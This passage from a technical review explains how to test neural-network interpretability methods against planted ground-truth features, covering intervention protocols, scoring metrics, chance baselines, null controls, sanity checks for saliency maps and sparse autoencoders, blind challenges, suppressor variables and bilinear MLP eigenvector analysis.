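Scrambling a feature, as Shah and colleagues did, is convenient when there are many inputs, but swapping it for the other class's version gives clearer evidence. If scrambling drops accuracy to 50%, the network may rely entirely on that feature, or it may just handle unusual inputs badly. After a swap, a network that relies entirely on the feature will be wrong almost every time, which the unusual inputs alone are unlikely to cause.

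Changing features one at a time can miss redundancy. If a network takes a majority vote among three copies of a feature, changing any one copy has no effect, so all three look irrelevant. Experimenters therefore need to change related features together as well as separately.

Some of the test inputs should be combinations that never occurred in training. It is reasonable to expect the network to classify these correctly, since Paren's MLPs classified test inputs perfectly after learning a parity rule on 16 bits from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. But errors on very unfamiliar inputs can be poor evidence of how the network normally behaves. The bird-image framework that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend avoids this problem by including images with missing parts in the training data, but the extra images also affect what the network learns.

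Finally, the researcher repeats everything with different random starting weights, because a single network may succeed by luck. Hermann and Lampinen used five runs per condition, and Lampinen and colleagues used ten in their main MLP experiment. The researcher needs to report the results for each network separately. If flipping a feature changes the output half the time on average, every network may use it partly, or half of them may use it fully and the others not at all.

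### A worked example

Suppose the planted rule is again x₁ AND x₂, with five binary inputs, but the generator makes x₃ equal to x₁ in 90% of examples and never sets both x₄ and x₅ to 1. The training data can then contain only 24 of the 32 possible inputs, and the other eight can serve as withheld combinations.

The results below are invented. Each row gives the exact scores for one function that a run might produce. In a real test, the researcher would see the scores but not the second column. The fresh data used to measure accuracy comes from the training generator, and the flips cover all 32 inputs.

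| Run | Function learned | Accuracy, fresh data | Accuracy, withheld inputs | Output changes when x₁ flips (x₂ = 1) | Output changes when x₂ flips (x₁ = 1) | Output changes when x₃ flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ AND x₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | x₃ AND x₂ | 95% | 75% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | x₂ AND (x₁ OR x₃) | 97.5% | 87.5% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | x₁ AND x₂, but 0 if x₄ = x₅ = 1 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
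| 5 | always 0 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only run 1 has the right score in every column, so it is the only network for which "x₁ and x₂" is the correct answer. A faithful method would identify x₂ and x₃ in run 2, and all three inputs in run 3. Run 5 uses none of the inputs but still passes the test on x₃, so checking only the distractors isn't enough.

The problem in run 4 is the easiest to miss, because the network has perfect accuracy on fresh data and ignores x₃. But many attribution methods alter inputs, and if one flips x₄ in an input with x₄ = 0 and x₅ = 1, it produces a withheld combination on which the network behaves differently. The method may then correctly report that x₄ matters, but this will be scored as an error against the answer key.

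A perfectly faithful method would match the planted answer in only one of these five runs, and its average score of 20% would be due to failed training rather than a flaw in the method. The researcher can discard the failed networks, provided they set the criteria before applying the interpretability method and report the number of failures. But with four failures out of five, it would be better to repair the generator by making x₃ independent of x₁ and including the missing combinations.

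Researchers can also avoid relying on training to produce the planted features. One way is to set the weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that ground truth from synthetic data is trustworthy only with handcrafted models. Another way is to derive the ground truth from the trained network. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues convert a network with piecewise linear neurons, such as ReLUs, into an exactly equivalent decision tree and calculate each input's importance from the tree. This works even if the network learned the wrong rule. However, the trees can become too complex to read, the conversion may not scale to image tasks, and the scores depend on a particular definition of importance.

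### Which inputs matter, and how they combine

The protocol shows which inputs affect the output, but it shows much less about how the network combines them. For example, flipping x₁ changes the output for half of all inputs whether the rule is x₁ AND x₂ or x₁ OR x₂. Checking the individual cases distinguishes the two rules. When there are too many cases to check them all, some uncertainty remains. If 1,000 random flips of a distractor produce no change, such flips could still change the output up to about 0.3% of the time.

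Even a complete list of outputs leaves the internal mechanism open, as it did for the MLP on the MONK's problems. Besides the one-neuron network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), this network with three hidden neurons and no biases also computes x₁ AND x₂:

½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ½·ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The two agree on all 32 inputs, so no intervention on those inputs can tell them apart. If an interpretability method is meant to show what individual neurons do, the researcher also has to check its results against the weights or the hidden activity.

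## Scoring recovery and ruling out chance

When a network has passed these checks, the researcher can run the interpretability method on it and compare the method's output with the planted features. A score makes the comparison precise, but every score misses some kinds of error, and random answers often score higher than people expect.

### Scores and the errors they hide

In the earlier rule, 16 binary inputs form eight pairs, and the label is true if both members of at least one pair are on. If a method reports a list of pairs, precision is the fraction of reported pairs that the researcher planted, and recall is the fraction of planted pairs that the method reported. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Exact recovery requires the reported rule to give the planted label for every possible input. The last column below gives a less strict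 measure, the share of the 65,536 possible inputs on which the reported and planted rules agree.

| Reported pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight planted pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes | 100% |
| Seven planted pairs | 100% | 88% | 93% | no | 97% |
| Seven planted pairs and a wrong one | 88% | 88% | 88% | no | 96–97% |
| One planted pair | 100% | 13% | 22% | no | 35% |
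| All 120 possible pairs | 7% | 100% | 13% | no | 90% |

Precision does not measure omissions, and recall does not measure false reports. F1 combines the two, so a low score does not show which kind of error occurred, and a reported pair with one correct member counts as just as wrong as a pair of unrelated inputs. Agreement is far too easy to achieve here, because about 90% of all inputs contain a complete pair, so the answer "always true" would agree with the planted rule about 90% of the time. Exact recovery does not show how close a failed report came. It should also accept an equivalent rule in different words, like the chain of definitions that one program returned for the MONK's problems.

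The score should count pairs rather than inputs, since the counting shortcut also uses all 16 inputs.

When the planted feature is an image template or a direction, the usual score is cosine similarity. For a neuron's weights w and a template t, it is w·t / (‖w‖‖t‖), the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the patterns are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It ignores the vectors' lengths, and a neuron can match the template perfectly even if its output weight is 0 and it contributes nothing to the output. Even two images with independent random brightness values between 0 and 1 score about 0.75, because all the values are positive, so it is safer to subtract each image's mean first.

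When there are several planted and several reported directions, the researcher has to decide which ones to compare. Suppose the planted directions A and B are perpendicular, and a method reports one direction halfway between them and another perpendicular to both. If each planted direction is compared with its nearest reported direction, A and B both score 0.71 because they match the same mixture. One-to-one matching uses each reported direction only once, so one planted direction scores 0.71, the other scores 0, and the average falls to 0.35.

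*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses one-to-one matching to score sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each entry in the list, with its direction and its activity, is a latent. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing of latents and planted directions with the highest total similarity, and the score is the average similarity over the pairs. However, the number of pairs is the smaller of the two counts, so a method that reports 1,000 directions for eight planted ones is not penalized for the other 992. The paper also reports uniqueness, the number of different planted features that the latents match best divided by the number of latents, which reveals duplicates. Neither score gives proper credit when the network itself has divided one feature between two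 neurons.

A score that doesn't use the planted answer can be high even when a method recovers almost none of the planted directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activity from 3,200 planted directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. When all the directions were equally common, three of four SAE designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activity, but one of these three matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, matched 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions. The other designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

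### How well a random answer scores

Suppose a method has to name the partner of each of the 16 inputs in the pairs example. A random guess among the other 15 inputs is right with probability 1/15, so guessing for all 16 gets 16/15, or about one, right on average. If the guesses are independent, there is a 9% chance of getting at least three right and a 2% chance of getting at least four. Dividing the inputs into eight pairs at random has a 1 in 2,027,025 chance of recovering all the planted pairs.

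These probabilities apply to one attempt. If a researcher tries 20 settings of a useless method, and each produces an independent random answer, there is about a one in three chance that at least one setting gets four or more partners right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* retells a famous example of this problem from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran a standard analysis. They deliberately left out the correction for testing many places at once, so the analysis picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

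Searching for the best match among many neurons has the same effect. Suppose we compare a planted template of 64 pixels with the random weights of 128 neurons. The cosine similarity between a random vector and a fixed one in D dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√D, which is 0.125 for 64 pixels. The largest of 128 such values is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above 0, or about one third, so a match of that size is no evidence of recovery. A best match above about 0.41 would occur by chance only once in 20 searches. With eight templates, there are 1,024 comparisons, and the best match is usually close to 0.4.

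Smooth images raise the chance level further. If every 2-by-2 block of pixels has a single value in both the weights and the template, each image has only 16 independent values, and the best of 128 random matches scores about 0.6. A researcher therefore can't use one threshold for all weight images.

By the same reasoning, the best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Korznikov and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.8, which is far higher, so chance can't explain TopK's nearly complete recovery.

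### Null controls

Calculations like these assume that the weights are independent random numbers. Real networks have structure from their architecture, inputs and training, and a null control measures how much of a score that structure can produce. The researcher repeats the whole analysis where there is nothing to find. For example, a trained network that scores above 99 untrained networks has a p-value of 1/100, the probability that it would rank first among the 100 if training made no difference. Beating untrained networks is often harder than beating random guessing. The untrained BERT model described earlier did better than guessing at sentiment, so a trained model would have to beat the untrained one before anyone could credit its training.

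The weights of untrained networks differ from those of trained ones in many ways unrelated to the planted rule. A network trained on shuffled labels is a closer comparison, because it has gone through training but had no rule to learn. If a generator produces thousands of examples from only 32 possible inputs, however, shuffling gives the same input both labels, and the network may just learn to give a constant output. Assigning one fixed random label to each distinct input avoids this.

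Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made both controls well known. A saliency map gives each pixel in an image an attribution score. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The networks included an MLP trained on MNIST. The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed because its maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

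For some methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores stayed similar. But when the comparison took the sign of each pixel's score into account, the correlation fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

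In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and a person could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task could produce such a failure. In an MNIST image, the digit is the only object, so a correct map of a trained network and a map of an untrained one may both show the digit. They designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps looked clearly different from those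 of an untrained network. They compared example images rather than scores, but their objection is sound, because a null control is only informative if the correct answer for the trained network differs from what an untrained network would produce.

The third control is a template that the researcher never planted. If the images contain a T, the researcher also searches the weights for an L of the same size and brightness. If the L matches the weights as well as the T does, the neurons probably respond to any compact bright shape.

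Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, applied this idea to the scores themselves, using 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activity to check whether popular scores rose with the SAEs' true similarity to the planted directions. One score, Targeted Probe Perturbation, measures whether deleting latents impairs detection of one feature but not of related ones. At its usual setting, its correlation with true similarity was −0.03 on features the SAEs were expected to learn and 0.42 on the negative control, which consisted of rarer features beyond the SAEs' capacity.

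Chanin also included a positive control, an artificial SAE built directly from the planted answer. On another score, Spurious Correlation Removal, this perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Any planted-feature test can include the same check with almost no extra work, by scoring the planted answer and seeing whether it gets full marks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

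Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and start by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAEs get better scores on trained transformers than on random ones. They used the Pythia family of models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and prepared five versions of each:

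- the normal trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise for every token, so that a word had no consistent embedding

They trained SAEs on the activity of each version while it processed 100 million tokens of ordinary text, then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A large language model read passages that activated a latent and wrote a short explanation of what the latent responded to. It then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages had activated the latent. The score was the probability of ranking a correct highlighting above an incorrect one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

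In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in the smallest models. Other standard measures, such as how well the SAE reproduced the activity, were also broadly similar for the two versions.

Explanations for random models could be correct. In one untrained model, a latent responded to the word "papers", and the explanation mentioned that word. A random network gives the same token similar activity each time, so an SAE can find a direction for it. As with the untrained BERT model, the information came from the input. A high explanation score shows that someone can describe when a latent is active, which is a much weaker result than finding something the network learned.

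Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In the random models it stayed low, with most latents tied to one or a few tokens. Their result counts against using an average score as proof that SAEs learn something from training, but they do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from it. They studied only one family of language models.

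Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They either froze some of its weights at random values or kept its directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest. On a similar explanation test, these partly random SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

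### Blind testing and Casper's challenges

Even with null controls, a researcher who knows the planted rule can find it in an ambiguous result. In a blind test, one person writes the rule and trains the network, and a second person interprets the network and commits to an answer before seeing the rule. The second person must not receive material that gives the rule away, such as a weight plot already sorted by it. Adding null networks gives the test a clear chance level. If the second person gets ten networks, five trained on the rule and five on shuffled labels, the chance of sorting them all correctly by guessing is 1 in 252.

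Stephen Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports on two public tests of this kind from 2023. Casper trained two small networks with secret labelling rules and asked people to recover the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, spending about 24 working hours on each.

The first network was a small image classifier trained on MNIST digits. The secret rule added up the absolute pixel differences between each image and one particular handwritten 1. Images with a small or large total got the label 1, and those in between got 0. In a layer of 200 neurons, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 that detected the shape of the 1, 31 that detected its negative, and 121 that did nothing useful. The network output 1 if either of the first two groups responded strongly.

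Their version of the rule multiplied matching pixels instead of subtracting them. It looks different, but the two are almost equivalent. If the pixels of an image x lie between 0 and 1, and those of the reference image c are all exactly 0 or 1, then

Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2·Σx(c − ½)

so a middling difference is the same thing as a middling product. Their rule gave the same label as the network on 96.2% of images. They also replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on another image that, according to their explanation, should have the same effect. This left 93% to 94% of the network's answers unchanged.

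The test was not perfectly blind, because Casper had published the picture of the 1 as a hint. One person found the rule by experimenting with the network without looking inside it. Casper regrets the hint but is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that received two whole numbers from 0 to 112. Its secret rule combined several inequalities, powers and a remainder. The network labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that it had mostly memorised the shapes that the labels form on a grid of all the pairs, and filled in the gaps from nearby examples, rather than learning the rule. Internally, it combined two learned patterns over the grid and answered 1 where both were strong enough. They argued that it was not practicable to work out the original formula from this network.

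This solution fails completely when scored on exact recovery of the planted rule, but it succeeds as a faithful account of the network, and Casper accepted it as solved "with an asterisk". Casper also takes it as a reason to doubt that networks usually contain neat programs, but one transformer trained on a deliberately awkward formula is weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* continue the format with new small networks each month, apart from a summer break. The puzzles are only partly blind, since solvers know the task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence, and have to find the network's algorithm.

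### Testing human readers with Two4Two

Some methods produce pictures for people to interpret, so testing these methods requires human participants. With natural photographs, participants may rely on what they already know about the objects. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) avoids this by generating images of two invented animals, each made of eight blocks. Peaky has its arms moved inwards and Stretchy has them moved outwards. The researcher can independently control the animal's colour, rotation, posture and block shape, as well as the background.

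They planted arm position as the main feature and also made colour and rotation predictive. The arm positions of the two animals overlapped slightly, so the network could improve its predictions by using the other two features. They then showed 30 people a grid of images arranged by the network's output and asked them to rate several hypotheses about what it used. Of the participants, 83% correctly accepted arm position, 47% rotation and 43% colour. The questionnaire also included two irrelevant features, which 90% and 83% rejected.

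The participants saw only images and outputs, with no interpretability method, so these figures are a baseline. A method that helps people understand the network should help more of them notice colour and rotation without leading them to accept irrelevant features. With only 30 participants, a result of 43% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 61%, so showing a modest improvement would take considerably more people.

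## Reading first-layer weights as images

Hinton's black and white rectangles were an early way of showing weights as an image. This is still one of the easiest interpretability methods to try, because it needs only the network's weights and a person can look over a small first layer in a minute. But the images are easy to misread, even when the network has learned exactly the planted rule.

### Weights as templates

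The scikit-learn example draws a neuron by arranging its 784 incoming weights row by row in a 28-by-28 grid, so each weight appears where its pixel was in the image. All the pictures share one grey scale, with the most negative weights black and the most positive ones white.

Before the ReLU, a neuron with weights w and bias b computes w·x + b. The dot product equals

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. If all inputs have the same length ‖x‖, the dot product is largest when θ is 0, which means that the input is a copy of the weights up to a positive factor. A neuron whose picture looks like a T therefore responds most strongly to a T, and the picture serves as a template.

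Training tends to produce templates because each update in plain gradient descent adds multiples of the training images to the weights. If the updates raise a neuron's output on images with a T and lower it on images with an L, the T builds up as light pixels and the L as dark ones. Random backgrounds largely cancel out.

The condition about length matters in practice. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on the four pixels of a small T and 0 on the other 60 pixels of an 8-by-8 image. A white T on a black background gives a dot product of 4, but so does an entirely white image. If we dim the white image until its length matches the T's, its dot product falls to 1. Most datasets contain both bright and dark images, so a neuron whose weights look like a T may also respond to overall brightness.

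### Different pictures of the same function

Some of what a weight image shows has no effect on the network's outputs. In plain gradient descent, a weight changes in proportion to the brightness of its pixel. If a pixel is black in every training image, as some at the edge of MNIST images are, its weight keeps its random starting value, so the weight image has a noisy border however well the network has learned. Weight decay gradually removes this noise. At Hinton's rate of 0.2% per update, these weights shrink to about 14% of their starting values after 1,000 updates.

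Correlated pixels also allow different weights to produce the same output. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, only the sum of their weights matters. Weights of 3 and −1 then have the same effect as 1 and 1, but the first pair looks like speckle and the second like part of a smooth stroke. Weight decay favours the smooth pair because the squares of its weights add up to 2 rather than 10.

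Rescaling weights between layers also changes the picture. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output. On a shared grey scale, that neuron's picture gains contrast and the others fade towards grey. Multiplying each picture by the size of the neuron's outgoing weights before drawing it can correct this. It also blanks out the pictures of neurons that contribute nothing to the output. This is a safer way to identify unused neurons than relying on scikit-learn's suggestion that unstructured weights may belong to them.

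Adding random noise to the training inputs has a subtler effect. For a single linear neuron trained to minimise squared error, independent noise ε with variance σ² on every pixel gives an average error of

E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

The extra term penalizes squared weights, so the noise acts like weight decay. The equation doesn't hold exactly for a network with hidden layers, but noise still tends to discourage large weights on pixels that rarely help. Unlike rescaling, the noise changes the function the network computes, although this may barely affect accuracy on ordinary images.

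How smooth or noisy a first-layer weight image looks is weak evidence of whether the network has learned a planted shape.

### Weights that cancel noise

Even a clean weight image can highlight inputs unrelated to the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) analysed this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers in that field often took a large weight on a sensor to mean that the sensor had picked up the brain activity of interest.

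Their simplest example is the suppressor variable described earlier, with x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where the noise n is independent of the target s. The weights w = (1, −1) recover s exactly, but a picture of their absolute values would make the two inputs look equally strong.

Haufe and colleagues correct the weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ. If s has variance S and n has variance N, the rows of Σ are (S + N, N) and (N, N). Then

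Σw = (S + N − N, N − N) = (S, 0)

which is (1, 0) up to scale. The correction works because each entry of Σw is the covariance between one input and the output w·x. The output here is s, and x₂ is independent of s. Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it extracts the signal from the inputs, and Σw a pattern, because it describes how the signal appears in them.

Noise-cancelling weights can also be positive, and larger than the weights on informative inputs. In another of their examples, two classes differ in their average x₁ but not in their average x₂, and the noise in the two inputs is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum. Multiplying the weights by the covariance again gives the pattern (1, 0).

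They also ran a planted-feature test with 64 inputs arranged in an 8-by-8 grid. The planted signal was two blobs of opposite sign in the upper left and lower left corners. A much stronger distractor signal appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each and fitted three versions of logistic regression, a linear classifier, to each.

| Compared with the planted pattern | Correlation |
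|---|---|
| Weights, no regularisation | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty on absolute values | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squares | 0.76 |
| Corrected patterns | 0.96–0.99 |
| Covariance of each input with the label | 0.96–0.99 |

All three versions put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. They did so consistently across the datasets, so a significance test would have wrongly indicated that the corner contained signal.

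The last row of the table shows that the covariance between each input and the label recovers the planted pattern as well as the correction does, without any classifier. Haufe and colleagues show that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the two calculations give the same pattern up to scale. A high recovery score for the correction therefore doesn't show that it has revealed anything about the classifier.

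### Two readings of the weight on x₂

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two possible ground truths for this example, the features statistically related to the target (only x₁) and the features that influence the model (both x₁ and x₂). The weight on x₂ correctly describes the model, because raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, but it is a false positive if we read it as showing that x₂ is statistically related to the target.

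The same paper gives a medical example. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. Such a model uses the patient's sex, but it would be wrong to conclude from its weights that sex affects the risk of disease.

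*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises methods that assign importance to variables unrelated to the target, and Clark and colleagues build the same criterion into their nonlinear image benchmark. But x₂ is unrelated to the target only on its own. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that x₂ becomes informative about the target once x₁ is known. For example, if x₁ is 5, learning that x₂ is 2 tells us that s is 3.

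The right answer depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues describe a surgeon who needs to know where the brain signal comes from to decide where to cut. The surgeon needs the pattern. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if the sensor for x₂ breaks needs the weights. A planted-feature test of faithfulness also concerns how the output depends on each input, so its answer key should include x₂.

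The correction can even make an explanation less faithful. Suppose we add a third input, x₃ = s, which the model ignores, so the weights are (1, −1, 0). The covariance of x₃ with the output is S, so the corrected pattern is (1, 0, 1). This pattern omits x₂, which the model uses, and includes x₃, which the model ignores.

### When the correction is valid

Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear model with linearly independent outputs has exactly one matching description of the form x = Aŝ + ε. Here ŝ is the list of the model's outputs, and ε is whatever remains of the inputs, which must be uncorrelated with those outputs. If the columns of W hold the weights for each output, then

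A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. With a single output, this is just Σw divided by the output's variance.

The theorem guarantees a correct pattern for what the model extracts, which may differ from the planted signal. If a poorly trained model has weights (1, −½), its output is s + n/2. With S = N = 1, the pattern before scaling is (1.5, 0.5). x₂ reappears in the pattern because the output still contains noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

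Regularisation cannot replace the correction. A penalty strong enough to remove x₂ would leave weights of (1, 0), which look ideal, but the output would be s + n, which still contains the noise. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the weights already have the same shape as the pattern, because Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. A researcher who writes the generator can meet this condition, but natural images and brain recordings almost never do.

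### Why the correction fails in a nonlinear network

A hidden neuron's sum is linear in the inputs, so we could multiply each neuron's weights by Σ and draw the result. This gives a valid pattern for that neuron's sum, but the network may cancel noise only when it combines the neurons. For example, the network

ReLU(x₁ + 10) − ReLU(x₂ + 10)

outputs x₁ − x₂ = s as long as both inputs stay above −10. The corrected pattern is (S + N, N) for the first neuron and (N, N) for the second. Both include x₂, although the first neuron doesn't use x₂ and the final output contains no noise.

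Applying the correction to the whole network creates a different problem. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses the standard formula for the best linear approximation to a network f, which has weights Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, f(x)). Multiplying these weights by the input covariance leaves Cov(x, f(x)), which measures only how the output rises or falls with each input on average.

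That average can be zero for every planted input. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use inputs x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, making this a form of exclusive-or with x₃ as a suppressor. The product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so its sign determines the label. The product's covariance with each input is 0, so the correction removes the planted inputs along with the suppressor.

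A local version can work better. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient of the function is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor appears as important as x₁. If s₁ and s₂ have variance 1, multiplying the gradient by the input covariance gives (1, 2, 0), whatever the variance of d. Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation around one input and corrects it using nearby training examples. It fits the pattern to the approximation's output because a pattern fitted to the true label would explain the task instead of the model.

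PatternLocal needs enough training examples near each input. The exact cancellation relies on the covariance of the whole dataset. A narrow neighbourhood generally has a different covariance, so some weight on the suppressor can remain. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) presents PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which instead learn a separate pattern for every neuron, but Gjølbye and colleagues note that these methods have shown weaknesses on nonlinear data with suppressors.

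### Images from a bilinear MLP

Another approach is to change the network so that its weights are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the ReLU with multiplication. Each hidden neuron a has two lists of weights, wₐ and vₐ, and computes

(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x)

The score for a class is a weighted sum of these products, with output weights pₐ. Everything in the sum is a product of two inputs, so it is a quadratic form:

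score = Σₐ pₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx

The matrix Q has one row and one column for each input. An entry on the diagonal gives the effect of an input's square, and entries off the diagonal describe pairs of inputs. The products xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, so we can average the two matching entries and make Q symmetric without changing any score:

Q = Σₐ pₐ · ½(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ)

There is one such matrix for each class. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, each of length 1, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. In terms of these, the score becomes

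xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector has one number per input, so it can be drawn as an image. The eigenvalue determines how strongly a match with the eigenvector counts for the class, or against it if negative. The MNIST network has a linear layer before the bilinear one, so Pearce and colleagues use that layer's weights to convert the eigenvectors back to pixels.

The rule x₁ AND x₂ shows how to read the result. One bilinear neuron can compute it as x₁x₂, with a weight of 1 on x₁ in one list and on x₂ in the other. Q then has ½ in the two entries for the pair and 0 everywhere else. Its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The score is

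¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂

Neither picture includes a distractor, but a single planted conjunction has produced two pictures, and neither of them represents the rule alone.

The square also makes the sign of an eigenvector arbitrary. If an image has a positive part and a negative part, an input that matches only one of them gives a large value, while an input that matches both gives a small one. Readers therefore can't treat light and dark as evidence for and against, as they might in an ordinary weight image.

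Some changes that make ordinary weight images misleading don't affect Q, such as multiplying wₐ by 10 and dividing vₐ by 10, or reordering the neurons. But suppressors still appear in its eigenvectors. If the target is s² and the network computes (x₁ − x₂)², the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (1, −1)/√2, which gives both inputs weights of equal size. The decomposition describes the network exactly, so it includes whatever the network uses to cancel noise.

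Eigenvectors can also mix separate planted features. For the score x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the eigenvalue ½ occurs twice. The vectors (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 each involve one pair of inputs, but (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 are equally valid and each combine both pairs. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their eigenvectors may not correspond to single features, and that requiring them to be perpendicular may make them harder to interpret.

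### Gaussian noise and the MNIST pictures

On MNIST, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors responded to the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors generally matched features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right.

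Pearce and colleagues then trained networks with different amounts of Gaussian noise added to the images. Without noise, the leading eigenvectors had large values on a few outlying pixels, which they took as a sign of overfitting. With more noise, the eigenvectors looked more like digits. A pixel that is almost always black can help with only a few training images, while the noise affects it in every image, so a large weight there probably hurts the network's performance more than it helps.

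Dropout had little effect, noise in smooth patches did not remove the overfitting, and shifting the training images made the features smoother but left blurred artefacts. The paper's main text reports that noise reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but measurements in an appendix, which are better evidence, show that noise increases it and weight decay reduces it.

The pictures changed much more than the accuracy. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found in *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, that noise in every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well made the pictures even cleaner but returned accuracy to about its original level. They conclude that many different sets of weights perform equally well and that regularisation may help select the readable ones.

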